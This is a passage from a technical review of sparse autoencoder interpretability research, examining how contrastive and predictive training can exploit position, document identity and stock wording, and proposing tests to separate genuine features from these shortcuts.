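The middle layers, including layer 12, contain another kind of feature that could mislead a temporal method. It stays active over long stretches of text, but its meaning seems to change from text to text. For example, one pair of opposed features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma towards one side or the other and asked a judge model which feature's example passages the output resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. They can't rule out that these features encode some general property that is hard to name. If the meaning does change, such a feature would persist very well, but no single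 description would fit it.

### A contrastive loss that fell while the model failed

The most direct evidence that contrastive training exploits position and document identity comes from training language models, not SAEs. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) splits language models into blocks that separate computers could train. No error signal passes from one block to the one before it, so every block except the last needs its own loss. In most of the paper's experiments, this loss was next-token prediction from the block's output. An appendix reports tests of contrastive losses on a 125-million-parameter model split into two blocks. These losses rewarded the first block if a small auxiliary network could pick out the block's own state at a later token from a set of negatives.

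In one run, the contrastive loss was the first block's only training signal, and the negatives came from the same sequence of 4,096 tokens. Guessing would give a loss of log 4,096, or 8.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss fell as low as 0.09 and was about 0.28 when the researchers stopped the run at step 4,000 of a planned 5,100. The block was therefore excellent at prediction by its own objective, since a loss of 0.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.28, or 76%, for the correct state among thousands.

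The complete model was useless, with a next-token loss that stalled near 7.25, compared with about 2.9 for models whose first block had learned from next tokens. Moon and colleagues found that the blocks had collapsed to encoding only position, not content. Position is enough to solve the task because every candidate in the sequence has a different one. They add that earlier work on contrastive prediction used convolutional encoders, which do not carry absolute position in this way.

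In another run they took the negatives from the same position in other sequences, so that position could no longer distinguish the candidates. They also added next-token prediction to the first block's loss. The contrastive loss still fell to about 0.5, far below the 2.8 that is the best a code with only positional information can do. The next-token term prevented a collapse, but the finished model paid for the contrastive one:

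| First block's training signal | Final loss above ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Next token and contrastive loss | +0.154 |
| Next token, with a simpler auxiliary network | +0.046 |
| Next token | +0.028 |
| Next two tokens | +0.017 |

Adding the contrastive loss therefore worsened the result by about 0.13 nats, while adding a second token to predict improved it slightly. Each configuration had a single seed. Two runs with identical settings differed by only about 0.0025 nats, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap fifty times as large, but a single pair is weak evidence of how much runs vary.

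### Why position alone cannot get below log B

The figure of 2.8 comes from the following argument. Suppose there are B candidates, the true partner and B − 1 negatives. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the true partner. If all candidates have the same position and the scores depend only on position, every candidate gets the same score. Each candidate then has probability 1/B, so the loss is log B.

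Random variation in the codes doesn't help. Suppose the scores vary for reasons unrelated to which sequence a token came from. The true partner is then no more likely than any negative to score highly, so its average loss equals the average over all candidates:

average of −log p(true) = average of (−log p₁ − … − log p_B)/B ≥ −log[(p₁ + … + p_B)/B] = log B

The inequality holds because the mean of negative logarithms is never smaller than the negative logarithm of the mean. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. A log B of 2.8 implies about 16 candidates.

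The observed loss of 0.5 therefore shows that the block's states contained information about which sequence they came from, but not what kind of information. Moon and colleagues attribute the loss to coarse document fingerprints, arguing that the task never required anything specific to the later text. But a text's topic would distinguish it from 15 random others as well as its formatting or its author's habits would. The damage to next-token prediction fits their explanation, because information about the topic should have been useful to the second block. They report no direct test of what the states contained.

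We can only infer how far these results apply to SAEs. In these runs, the contrastive loss could change the language model itself, whereas an SAE works with fixed activations and its reconstruction loss prevents a collapse into pure position. The run that kept next-token prediction is therefore the closer parallel, and it suggests that a second loss can prevent a collapse without removing the shortcut. The problem is probably milder in the Temporal SAE, where the contrastive loss may determine which features enter the high-level group, favouring those that identify a position or a document over those that describe a subject.

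### The Temporal SAE's decoys

Bhalla and colleagues draw the negatives from a shuffled batch and mention no matching by position. Anyone repeating the method should check how their released code samples the pairs. If it samples them as the paper describes, nearly every negative differs from the true partner in both position and document, so the dictionary can use either shortcut to lower the loss. In each of the two runs by Moon and colleagues, the choice of negatives removed one of these shortcuts.

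An invented dictionary shows how far position alone could go. Suppose every text has 500 tokens and the high-level code has 50 features, each active on a block of ten consecutive positions. Neighbours share their active feature nine times out of ten, while tokens from random positions in two texts share it once in 50. In a batch of 256 pairs, a constant code has a loss of log 256, or 5.55, in each direction. The best possible code, with a similarity of 1 for true partners and 0 for all others, reaches

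−1 + log(e + 255) = 4.55

The position code gets a loss of about 4.68, which is 87% of the possible improvement, even though it contains no information about any text. A code with one feature per document would reach the minimum exactly if no two pairs came from the same document. A low loss therefore doesn't show whether features represent a subject, a position or a document.

The range is so narrow because the printed loss has no temperature, a small constant by which many contrastive losses divide the similarities to magnify the differences between them. Without one, harder decoys also help less, because a decoy whose code is identical to the token's counts only e, or 2.7, times as much as a decoy with nothing in common. The Temporal SAE that Wang and colleagues retrained for comparison uses a temperature of 0.1, which raises the ratio to e¹⁰, about 22,000, and for 256 pairs lets the loss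 fall from 5.55 to 0.01. Its decoys are all the other pairs in the batch. These seem to include pairs from the same chunk, on which a code that only identified the document would do badly. The two versions may therefore learn rather different features, and results for one are weak evidence about the other.

Ablations of the original version give some evidence that it favours document identity. One probe predicts the number of the question a token came from, which is a document label. The table shows how the accuracy of five-feature probes on Pythia-160M changed when Bhalla and colleagues altered the method.

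| Change to the method | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner from a random earlier token, fewer than 25 back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| High-level group of 50% instead of 20% | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| High-level group of 10% instead of 20% | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

A more distant partner shares less local grammar with the current token, so the loss depends more on information that persists across the text. If that information were mainly the subject, both the subject and question scores should have risen, but only the question score did. Enlarging the high-level group also raised the question score, while the subject score rose by only 0.02. However, a question about mitosis and a question about photosynthesis have the same subject label, so some of the rise in the question score may reflect finer topics that the label ignores. The comparison with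 a plain penalty on change also showed that the contrastive loss does help with the subject.

The subject score may also partly reflect question identity. A probe that predicts question numbers must train on some tokens of a question and be tested on others, since a question absent from training would have no class. If the subject probe uses the same split, it can recover the subject by recognizing the question, because every question has just one subject. A probe limited to five features has little capacity to memorize dozens of questions, but a probe on all 16,000 features has plenty. A replication should keep all tokens of a question on the same side of the split when testing the subject probe.

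In one example, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one input. The eight most active features mostly switched at the joins, which a feature identifying the whole input would not do. But some kept firing in later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model retains earlier context and that the features reveal this, but a feature that marks the input rather than its current content would look similar. Since each passage appears in only one place, a feature could also switch because of position in the input. Reordering the passages would show whether the features move with them.

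The mixed-document control texts in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* come closer to separating the effects of position and document identity. Ordinary features faded faster in these texts than in natural ones. Position can't explain the difference, because both kinds of text have the same positions, but document identity can.

### Topic or fingerprint

Wang and colleagues took more precautions when they trained Cross-Chunk to predict a neighbouring passage. Because the model reads the two chunks separately and restarts the position numbers, neither chunk's activations reveal the other's text or its place in the document. After averaging, the only trace of position left is the chunk's length. The average position is 15.5 in a chunk of 32 tokens numbered from zero, and 255.5 in a chunk of 512. But training uses all 25 combinations of five chunk lengths, so one chunk's length should be little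 help in predicting the other's. The retrieval test and the persistence measure also compare chunks of matched length.

These measures largely remove the positional shortcut. The document-identity shortcut remains, because two passages from the same document share an author, format and source as well as a subject, and all of these help predict the neighbour's average activation.

The persistence measure doesn't separate them either. Wang and colleagues calculate how often a feature fires in both of two adjacent chunks, and subtract how often it fires in both of two chunks from different documents. This stops a feature from scoring well just because it fires everywhere. A feature that is active in a share p of all documents, and never changes within one, has a lift of

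p − p² = p(1 − p)

A perfectly persistent feature in 30% of documents (p = 0.3) scores 0.21, whether it stands for volcanoes or for badly scanned pages. Common features also score higher. A perfectly persistent feature in 1% of documents scores only 0.0099, so an average over features partly reflects how often they fire. Cross-Chunk had the highest average, but the comparison would be easier to interpret between features of equal frequency.

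The retrieval test raises the same question. For each query chunk, the candidates were one other chunk from its document and 748 chunks from other documents. The number of words shared by the query and its partner, divided by the number of distinct words in the two chunks together, was at most 0.10. Two chunks with 100 distinct words each could still share 18. Cross-Chunk's codes placed the partner among the top five for 77.0% of queries, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE and 0.7% by chance.

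A code can do this by narrowing the candidates to a small group. Suppose it only sorts texts into equal groups and ranks the members of the query's group at random. It reaches 77% if the group has 6.5 candidates, because 5/6.5 is 0.77. About one random chunk in 136 then falls in the same group as the partner. For the Temporal SAE's 64.1%, the figure is one in 110. Sorting by broad genre is not enough, since a genre that made up a twentieth of the collection would leave about 38 candidates and a score of 13%. Sorting by a fairly narrow topic would be enough, as would sorting by genre and a few habits of style. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because Wang and colleagues describe no decoys chosen to share the partner's topic.

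Whether topic should count as a shortcut depends on the claim. If the goal is to find related passages that use different words, the code should capture topic but not a fingerprint of the individual document. If the claim is that a code contains information about what comes next, even topic may belong among the obvious predictors that the code has to beat. Testing on other documents about the same subject can distinguish topic from a fingerprint, because only topic information helps there.

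In another experiment, Wang and colleagues encoded scientific papers from eight fields and assigned each recent paper the majority field of its ten nearest neighbours among older papers. Cross-Chunk was right for 77.4% of papers, the Temporal SAE for 74.4%, BatchTopK for 74.5% and Mean-Chunk for 73.6%. Features that identify a single paper can't help here, because all the neighbours are other papers, and format is less likely to help because papers from one archive share much of it. Cross-Chunk's codes therefore contain information about the subject that carries over to new documents. Mean-Chunk scored 3.8 points lower than Cross-Chunk, which is evidence in favour of the predictive target. With 2,048 recent papers, the difference is probably more than sampling error, but this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

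The lead over the Temporal SAE is 3 points in the test with eight broad fields and 13 in retrieval. The two scales are not comparable, and such broad fields would hide an advantage on narrow topics. But the larger lead appears in retrieval, where fingerprints help, so that test is worth repeating with decoys that make fingerprints harder to use.

### Tests that separate the shortcuts

The simplest test measures how much of the score position alone can produce. Researchers average the code at each position over many training documents, then replace every test token's code with the average for its position and rerun the evaluation. They can do the same with distance from the last line break and the last full stop. The average can vary with position in any way, so this test also catches features that fire only in the middle of a text, which a rank correlation can miss.

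Matching tests need well-chosen decoys. The argument for log B applies to anything the decoys share with the partner, so the decoys determine which shortcuts can help.

| Decoys | Position helps | Document fingerprint helps | Topic helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, other positions | Yes | No | Little |
| Other texts, any position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other texts, same position | No | Yes | Yes |
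| Other texts on the same topic, same position | No | Yes | No |
| Same text, shifted to the same position | No | No | Little |

If 49 decoys share the partner's topic, a code that contains only topic information puts the partner in the top five at most 10% of the time. A higher score must come from more specific information. Researchers can find such decoys with subject labels or a separate text-matching system. They shouldn't use the SAE under test, because it would define "same topic" by its own codes. They also have to remove near-copies of the query's document.

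Moon and colleagues leave open how to suppress position and document identity at once. An evaluation can control for both, as in the last row of the table, even though each position in a text holds only one token. Chunk-level methods number every chunk from zero, so a distant chunk of the same length from the same document has the same positions as the neighbour. For a token-level SAE, researchers can run the document twice with different amounts of unrelated text in front, so that another passage lands on the partner's position. The code then has to distinguish the right passage of the right document. This is a fair test of a claim about what comes next, but not of a claim about topic, because a feature for a document's topic should be the same in both passages.

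Shifting text can also test single features. Researchers put 0, 100 or 400 unrelated tokens before a passage and record a feature's activation on the passage itself. A feature that responds to the passage's content should stay at roughly the same level, while a positional feature should change with the shift. Adding 400 to every position number instead would leave activations in Pythia and Gemma unchanged, because these models use only the distances between tokens. The test also needs several different fillers, because a feature might respond to something in one of them.

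Finally, researchers can test incremental prediction by adding the obvious predictors one at a time to see how much of a gain each shortcut explains. In the invented example below, the target is the activation 20 tokens later, and the entries are R² on new documents. The researchers represent a subject by the average activation of other documents on that subject, and a document by the average activation of its first 100 tokens.

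| Predictors besides the code | No code | Ordinary SAE | Predictive SAE | Predictive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Position, current token | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Position, current token, subject | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Position, current token, subject, document | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the incremental prediction is 0.41 − 0.36 = 0.05 for the ordinary SAE and 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06 for the predictive one. The predictive gain is 0.01, below the minimum of 0.02 set in advance, so the claim fails. Adding the subject lowers the gain by only 0.01, while adding the document's opening lowers it by 0.06, so most of what the predictive objective added was specific to the individual document. If adding the subject had lowered the gain from 0.08 to 0.02, the explanation would have been topic, and the researchers could have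 kept a narrower claim about topics. Before attributing the gain to a document fingerprint, they should repeat the calculation with finer subjects, such as "mitosis" instead of "biology", because the document's opening also contains topic information that a coarse label misses.

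## Shortcuts through templates and stock wording

A feature can pass every control for position and document identity and still respond only to wording. For example, researchers may label a feature "backtracking" when it only detects the word "wait", which often appears where a language model reconsiders a step. A heading like "Step 1", a stock phrase like "We are given" or the layout of a chat prompt can mislead researchers in the same way. Template features respond to such fixed wording, formatting or prompt structure.

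Predictive training could make these shortcuts more common. A numbered list or a formulaic style can run through a whole document, whereas a single "wait" takes up very little of it. Encoding the list or style can therefore help a code match neighbouring tokens or predict the next passage.

### Cue and content, two by two

To tell the cue from the content, researchers need passages with each of them alone.

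| | Someone changes the plan | Nobody changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| With "wait" | "Wait, the bridge is closed. We'll take the ferry." | "Wait here until the bridge opens." |
| Without "wait" | "The bridge is closed, so we'll take the ferry instead." | "The bridge opens at nine." |

Suppose two features fire on the following shares of such passages (the numbers are invented).

| Passage | Feature A | Feature B |
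|---|---|---|
| "Wait" and a change of plan | 90% | 90% |
| "Wait" only | 85% | 10% |
| Change of plan only | 8% | 70% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

For feature A, adding the cue raises the rate by 81 points on average, and adding the content raises it by 4. For feature B, the cue adds 12.5 points and the content 72.5. But if nearly all the reasoning texts in a collection contain both the cue and the content, and nearly all the other texts contain neither, comparing the two groups gives 90% against 5% for either feature. The features differ only in the two middle rows, where passages have the cue or the content but not both, and researchers usually have to write those passages themselves.

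### Why sparsity can favour a stock phrase

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect features like A. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of a cue that is always present, and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. They let g be random and spread evenly over n further directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains all n + 1 directions, which are perpendicular to one another, so any loss comes from the sparsity penalty alone.

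With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best code moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate and loses little. The variable part consists of many small coordinates, most of which can vanish. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives from the variable part is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

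This falls very quickly as n grows. For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared length. The variable part starts with the same squared length on average, but the share preserved depends on n.

| Directions in the variable part | Typical size of each coordinate | Squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
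| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | under 0.001% |

A TopK code has a similar but milder weakness in this range. If it can keep 20 coordinates and the variable part has 1,000, the largest 20 hold about 14% of the squared length.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that g is spread evenly. If every change of plan also shifted the activation in one common direction, that direction would be as easy to represent as "wait", and an SAE could learn it. This assumption rules out such a direction for reasoning, but whether one exists is much of what we want to find out. Ma and colleagues accept that the model is stylized and use it only to motivate their experiments.

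### Putting the cue into unrelated text

The experiments begin with the usual way of finding "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from a collection of reasoning traces and 1,000 from the Pile, limited to 64 tokens each, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every text. They ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

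The top 100 became the candidates. The researchers repeated this for six open models and two reasoning collections, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions. They also used several layers for some models and two alternative ranking measures, which brought the total to 22 configurations.

For each candidate, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few into texts from the Pile. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the text, and kept the one with the largest effect. They again measured the effect by Cohen's d, now between altered and unaltered texts. The table combines the 14 main configurations and counts a feature once for each configuration that selected it.

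| Effect of the inserted words | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible or not significant | 26% |

According to the abstract, inserting the words activates 45% to 90% of the candidates. This range covers the main configurations and includes small effects (across all 22 configurations, it is 43% to 96%). "Activates" is too strong a word for a small effect, which can be a rise of only a fifth of a standard deviation in a feature's average.

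The results also vary greatly between models. A large effect appeared in 1% to 2% of the candidates in Gemma-2-2B, 6% to 8% in Gemma-2-9B, and 39% to 66% in Gemma-3-4B. Several of the predictive SAE studies use Gemma-2-2B, and we can't assume that its features depend on single words as heavily as those in Gemma-3-4B.

A large effect proves that the cue is enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the feature ignores content. Feature B detects most changes of plan without the word "wait", yet it would also have failed this test if it had fired on half of the "wait"-only passages. Ma and colleagues paraphrased reasoning texts only for candidates with a negligible effect, so we don't know how the other 74% respond when the cue is removed and the reasoning remains.

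### Counterexamples from a language model

Single words and short phrases did not explain the remaining candidates well. Ma and colleagues sampled up to 20 of these candidates per configuration, 248 in all for the main experiments, and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to look for longer patterns. They gave Gemini the texts and words that activated a feature and had it propose a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

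The researchers ran these texts through the model under study. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation seen on reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against the feature if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each kind had counted against the feature. It then classified the feature using all the evidence.

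None of the 248 features met the criteria for genuine reasoning, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of another 117 features from three other models met the criteria either. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal opening of a problem. One feature in Gemma-3-4B had fired on step-by-step multiplication. It also fired on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts, but only when the text used words like "separately" and "individually".

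Comparing the two reasoning collections also suggests that the features depend on the style of the texts. For the same Gemma-3 model and layer, the two lists of 100 candidates shared only 11 to 32 features. Chance would produce fewer than one, so the overlap is not accidental, but a feature for reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists.

### Are the criteria too strict?

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, not to fire when a text merely contains the associated phrases, and to remain stable when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. They call this definition intentionally strict. It seems to me a reasonable standard in principle for calling something a "reasoning feature", though there are several objections to the test built on it.

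An unlimited search will defeat any detector that makes mistakes, so defeat alone doesn't show that a feature is a poor detector. Suppose a feature responds correctly to 90% of the texts written against it and its errors are independent. Fifty attempts of each kind would produce three failures of each kind in about 79% of searches, but two rounds would be enough in only 0.5%. Among the 153 features for which the appendix gives counts, two rounds were enough for 75%, so most of these features did far worse than a good but imperfect detector would.

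A more serious objection is that some of Gemini's texts "without reasoning" contain reasoning as Wang and colleagues define it. In their study of chunk-level SAEs, they test for five kinds of reasoning, including planning, which they define as organizing actions towards a goal. Texts about packing china or crossing a mountain pass describe steps towards a goal, so a planning feature ought to fire on them.

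Some paraphrases remove the content that the feature is supposed to detect. In one original, the writer thinks about how to answer a question on recent AI research. The paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. It contains no deliberation, so a feature for deliberation should not activate on it. Other paraphrases are fair, such as one that keeps the subtraction in a problem about stickers but drops the phrase "I need to". People who don't know the activations should check both kinds of paraphrase before anyone counts a missing activation as an error.

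The test also needs a positive control, and Ma and colleagues describe none. They could have trained a classifier on reasoning texts in many styles and put it through the same procedure. If the classifier failed too, the zero out of 248 would be little evidence about SAEs in particular.

Finally, according to the appendix, the researchers truncated the texts to 64 tokens, which limits what the search could find. If they kept the beginnings, they mostly saw how reasoning traces open, which would help explain why so many features responded to stock opening phrases. They would also rarely have seen a long solution change course. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast, and they leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features.

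### Taking the cue out

The cue-free test by Wang and colleagues fills in the missing row of the two-by-two table. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of the five kinds of reasoning. The researchers used 400 of each kind to choose one feature per method and kept 100 for testing. The model then wrote two new passages for each test passage, one that preserved the reasoning but avoided the telltale words and one that kept such words but removed the reasoning.

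Mean-Chunk had a recall of 66% on backtracking without the cue, compared with under 5% for both token-level baselines. Interpreting recall requires a false-positive rate, because a feature that always fires has a recall of 100%. Wang and colleagues set each feature's cutoff so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents from the Pile. Mean-Chunk's recall was therefore far above the false-positive limit, while the baselines' recall was below it.

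The 5% limit means at most 10 documents, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Even at exactly 5%, most results in a search for something rare would be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 documents contained backtracking, Mean-Chunk would find 66 of them and also flag 495 others, so only about 12% of its results would be correct.

Unrelated documents are also easy to reject. Passages with the cue but no backtracking are a harder test, and Wang and colleagues report that Mean-Chunk rejects them. Their combined score averages cue-free recall and cue-only rejection. A feature that never fires would score 50%, because it would have 0% recall and 100% rejection. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk that give more weight to predicting the neighbour scored 59.2% to 64.0%.

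The Temporal SAE's result is the most relevant to predictive training. It had the highest recall on the original passages, but its score of 25.9% means that its features fired on at least 48% of the cue-only passages. These features still depended on wording, even though neighbouring tokens were trained to agree. Mean-Chunk does better without predicting anything, perhaps because one "wait" makes up less than 1% of an average over 128 tokens, while a change of plan affects many tokens.

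The comparison is somewhat unfair to the baselines. The rewriting instructions removed words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and added such words to the cue-only passages. They included no words chosen this way for Mean-Chunk, which may have cues of its own. The scoring rule also affected the results, because each document received the highest score of any token or chunk, which gave token-level features hundreds of chances to fire and chunk-level features only a few. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's codes over chunks first, its recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points and its rejection of cue-only passages rose by 24 points. A replication should look for each method's cues separately and remove them all.

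Researchers could also remove cues during training by masking random tokens, so that a stock word appears less reliably with the content. This should weaken features for single words, but templates are harder to break up. With 20% of tokens masked, an eight-word heading still keeps six or more words about 80% of the time. Masking also doesn't make the content easier to represent. In the model by Ma and colleagues, removing the cue leaves the variable part as spread out as before, and a sparse code still drops most of that part. Researchers therefore need to run the same cue-free tests on a masked SAE as on any other.

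### When the test has a template

Fixed structure can also reveal the answers in the data used to score explanations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test in which a language model reads a feature's description and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, stores the results of many such tests.

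For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the software cut each activating text to the 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which put that activation in the middle of 91.3% of these texts. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" scored 0.979 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on texts that do and don't activate the feature) without using the description or the text. The language models given the test scored 0.838.

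Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software, partly by inference. With random marks on the non-activating texts, the rule would still reach 0.880. A different rule that uses only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 0.969.

How much such a rule can achieve follows from how differently the two kinds of text are marked:

best balanced accuracy = ½(1 + D)

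Here D is the largest difference between the two kinds of text in how often any given pattern of marks appears. In the current version of Delphi, a widely used scoring program, every non-activating text has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of activating texts do. This pattern alone gives D = 0.957 and an accuracy of 0.978. If both kinds of text were marked in the same way, D would be 0 and the rule would be no more accurate than guessing.

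It is less clear whether language models exploit these cues. Chen found only 16 items per model on which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the models got most of them right. A small scorer trained on such data did exploit the structure, reaching 83% of its usual score even when trained without any descriptions. With another scorer, moving the peak away from the middle and using longer texts lowered the average score from 0.478 to 0.331, but the ranking of features stayed broadly similar (correlation 0.73). The published rankings may therefore be sound even if the scores are too high.

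The risk is greater when researchers compare features that fire briefly with features that persist. If a feature fires about equally on all 17 tokens, the Neuronpedia procedure marks every token in both kinds of text, so the marks can't help a scorer tell them apart. The marks remain a usable cue when a feature fires briefly, so a scorer that used them would rate brief features more highly for reasons unrelated to their descriptions. Researchers can check for this by reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the description and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled among features. On texts cut at random offsets, Chen's main scorer fell from 0.331 to 0.013 with shuffled descriptions, which is good evidence that it had been using the descriptions.

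### Predicting an outcome and influencing it

A feature may predict an outcome because both depend on something else. In the preference data that Bhalla and colleagues explored, the responses that raters rejected were longer than those they chose (49.2 tokens against 37.8 on average). A feature that fires at random on 2% of all tokens would fire at least once in about 63% of responses of the average rejected length and 53% of responses of the average chosen length. It would predict rejection despite having no connection with anything the raters read, and deleting the words it fires on would affect their choices only by making the response shorter.

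Inside a language model, the same can happen if a later layer never uses a feature's direction. To check, researchers have to change the feature and watch the output. Ma and colleagues did this with the top three candidates from one layer of Gemma-3-12B. They added each feature's direction to the activations at twice its highest observed strength, then tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

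| Test | No steering | Feature 0 added | Feature 578 added | Feature 1053 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

The abstract describes minimal changes, but two of the features cut the GPQA score by about half or more. GPQA questions have four options, so a score of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. A push this strong might lower the score in any direction. Without a random direction of equal size for comparison, the experiment can't show whether these features matter for reasoning.

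Successful steering can also mislead. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a feature for "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait", which may then lead it to reconsider its answer. In this case, the feature influences reasoning only through the word. Researchers can test this by steering the model while preventing it from writing "wait". If the model no longer reconsiders its answer, the feature probably represents the word.

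The steering score of Wang and colleagues, on which Mean-Chunk did best, is a narrower test. A language model judged whether the output moved towards a feature's description, and each feature kept its best result from at least five strengths. Unchanged text scored 50, so a feature scored at least 50 if one strength was too weak to have any effect, and random variation in the judgements could only raise its score. Testing random directions with the same number of attempts would show how much of the score comes from this selection.

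### Testing a feature for templates

Researchers can combine these tests into one procedure and apply it to the predictive SAE and its baseline, choosing cutoffs that give both the same false-positive rate.

1. Inject the cue. For each feature, find the words, phrases and formats that activate it most, and insert them into unrelated text. Insert equally many random words into other copies, because any insertion disrupts a text and might change the activation.
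2. Remove the cue from passages that have the claimed content, and leave the rest as it is. The feature should keep most of its activation.
3. Paraphrase whole passages, so that longer patterns disappear too. Readers who don't know the activations should confirm that the content is still there, and that the cue-only passages really lack it.
4. Hold out whole templates. Choose the feature on some prompt formats, authors and collections, and test it on others. A random split puts the same template on both sides.
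5. Intervene. Remove the feature where it fires naturally, and compare the effect with that of removing other features of similar size. Then add it where it is absent, with and without the cue word available to the model.

The predictive gain should remain after the second, third and fourth steps. Suppose a predictive SAE detects 80% of ordinary backtracking passages and its baseline detects 60%, but after cue removal they detect 31% and 30%. Then nearly all of the 20-point gain came from recognizing stock wording.

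## What was lost in reconstruction

A predictive gain that passes every test for shortcuts can still make the dictionary worse at representing other information. If an SAE is limited to 20 active features per token, using some for lasting content leaves fewer for the current word or its grammar.

### Two objectives and one budget

Suppose an activation is the sum of three perpendicular parts, with length 5 for the current word, 3 for its grammatical role and 2 for the topic. The SAE can use only two features. If only reconstruction counts, it keeps the word and the grammatical role, and the squared error is 2² = 4. Keeping the topic instead of the grammatical role raises the squared error to 3² = 9. The activation's squared length is 38, so the unexplained share rises from 11% to 24%. But a predictive objective favours keeping the topic, because neighbouring tokens usually share a topic and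 often differ in grammatical role.

Training an SAE on a predictive loss as well as reconstruction almost unavoidably makes its reconstruction somewhat worse. At a given width and L0, it can at best equal the lowest possible reconstruction error on the training data, and only if the same dictionary is best for both reconstruction and prediction. Training never finds the exact minimum, so a predictive SAE may occasionally reconstruct slightly better than one trained only on reconstruction.

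Wang and colleagues measured this competition when they varied the weight on predicting the neighbouring passage in Joint-Chunk, which also reconstructs its own passage.

| Weight on the neighbour | FVE, own chunk | FVE, neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9263 | 0.6698 |
| 33% | 0.9163 | 0.6701 |
| 50% | 0.9045 | 0.6662 |
| 60% | 0.8966 | 0.6621 |

From the first row to the last, the unexplained variance of the code's own chunk rises 40%, from 0.0737 to 0.1034. Prediction of the neighbour doesn't improve, and it is unclear why. A heavier predictive term can therefore worsen reconstruction without making the code more predictive.

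### What to match

A fair baseline has the same width, L0, training data and number of training tokens as the predictive SAE. A baseline trained on too few tokens can do worse than the predictive SAE for that reason alone. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a log of one researcher's experiments, reports results for a Pythia-70M SAE with eight active features. With 50 million training tokens instead of 10 million, its FVE rose from 0.807 to 0.863, and the share of features that ever fired rose from 13% to 44%.

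SAEs trained on the same number of tokens don't always get the same amount of training, though. The Temporal SAE trains on pairs of adjacent tokens, and Bhalla and colleagues note that this requires smaller batches for the same memory. The difference is much larger for chunk-level methods. Wang and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same billion tokens, which gave the token-level SAEs a billion activations but the chunk-level ones only about five million averages. Researchers should therefore report tokens, training examples and update steps, and check that each SAE has stopped improving.

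Even perfectly matched SAEs allow only one comparison if they share a single L0. A curve of L0 against unexplained variance allows two, one at equal L0 and one at equal FVE. The results below are invented, for three SAEs of the same width.

| SAE | L0 | FVE | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Predictive | 20 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

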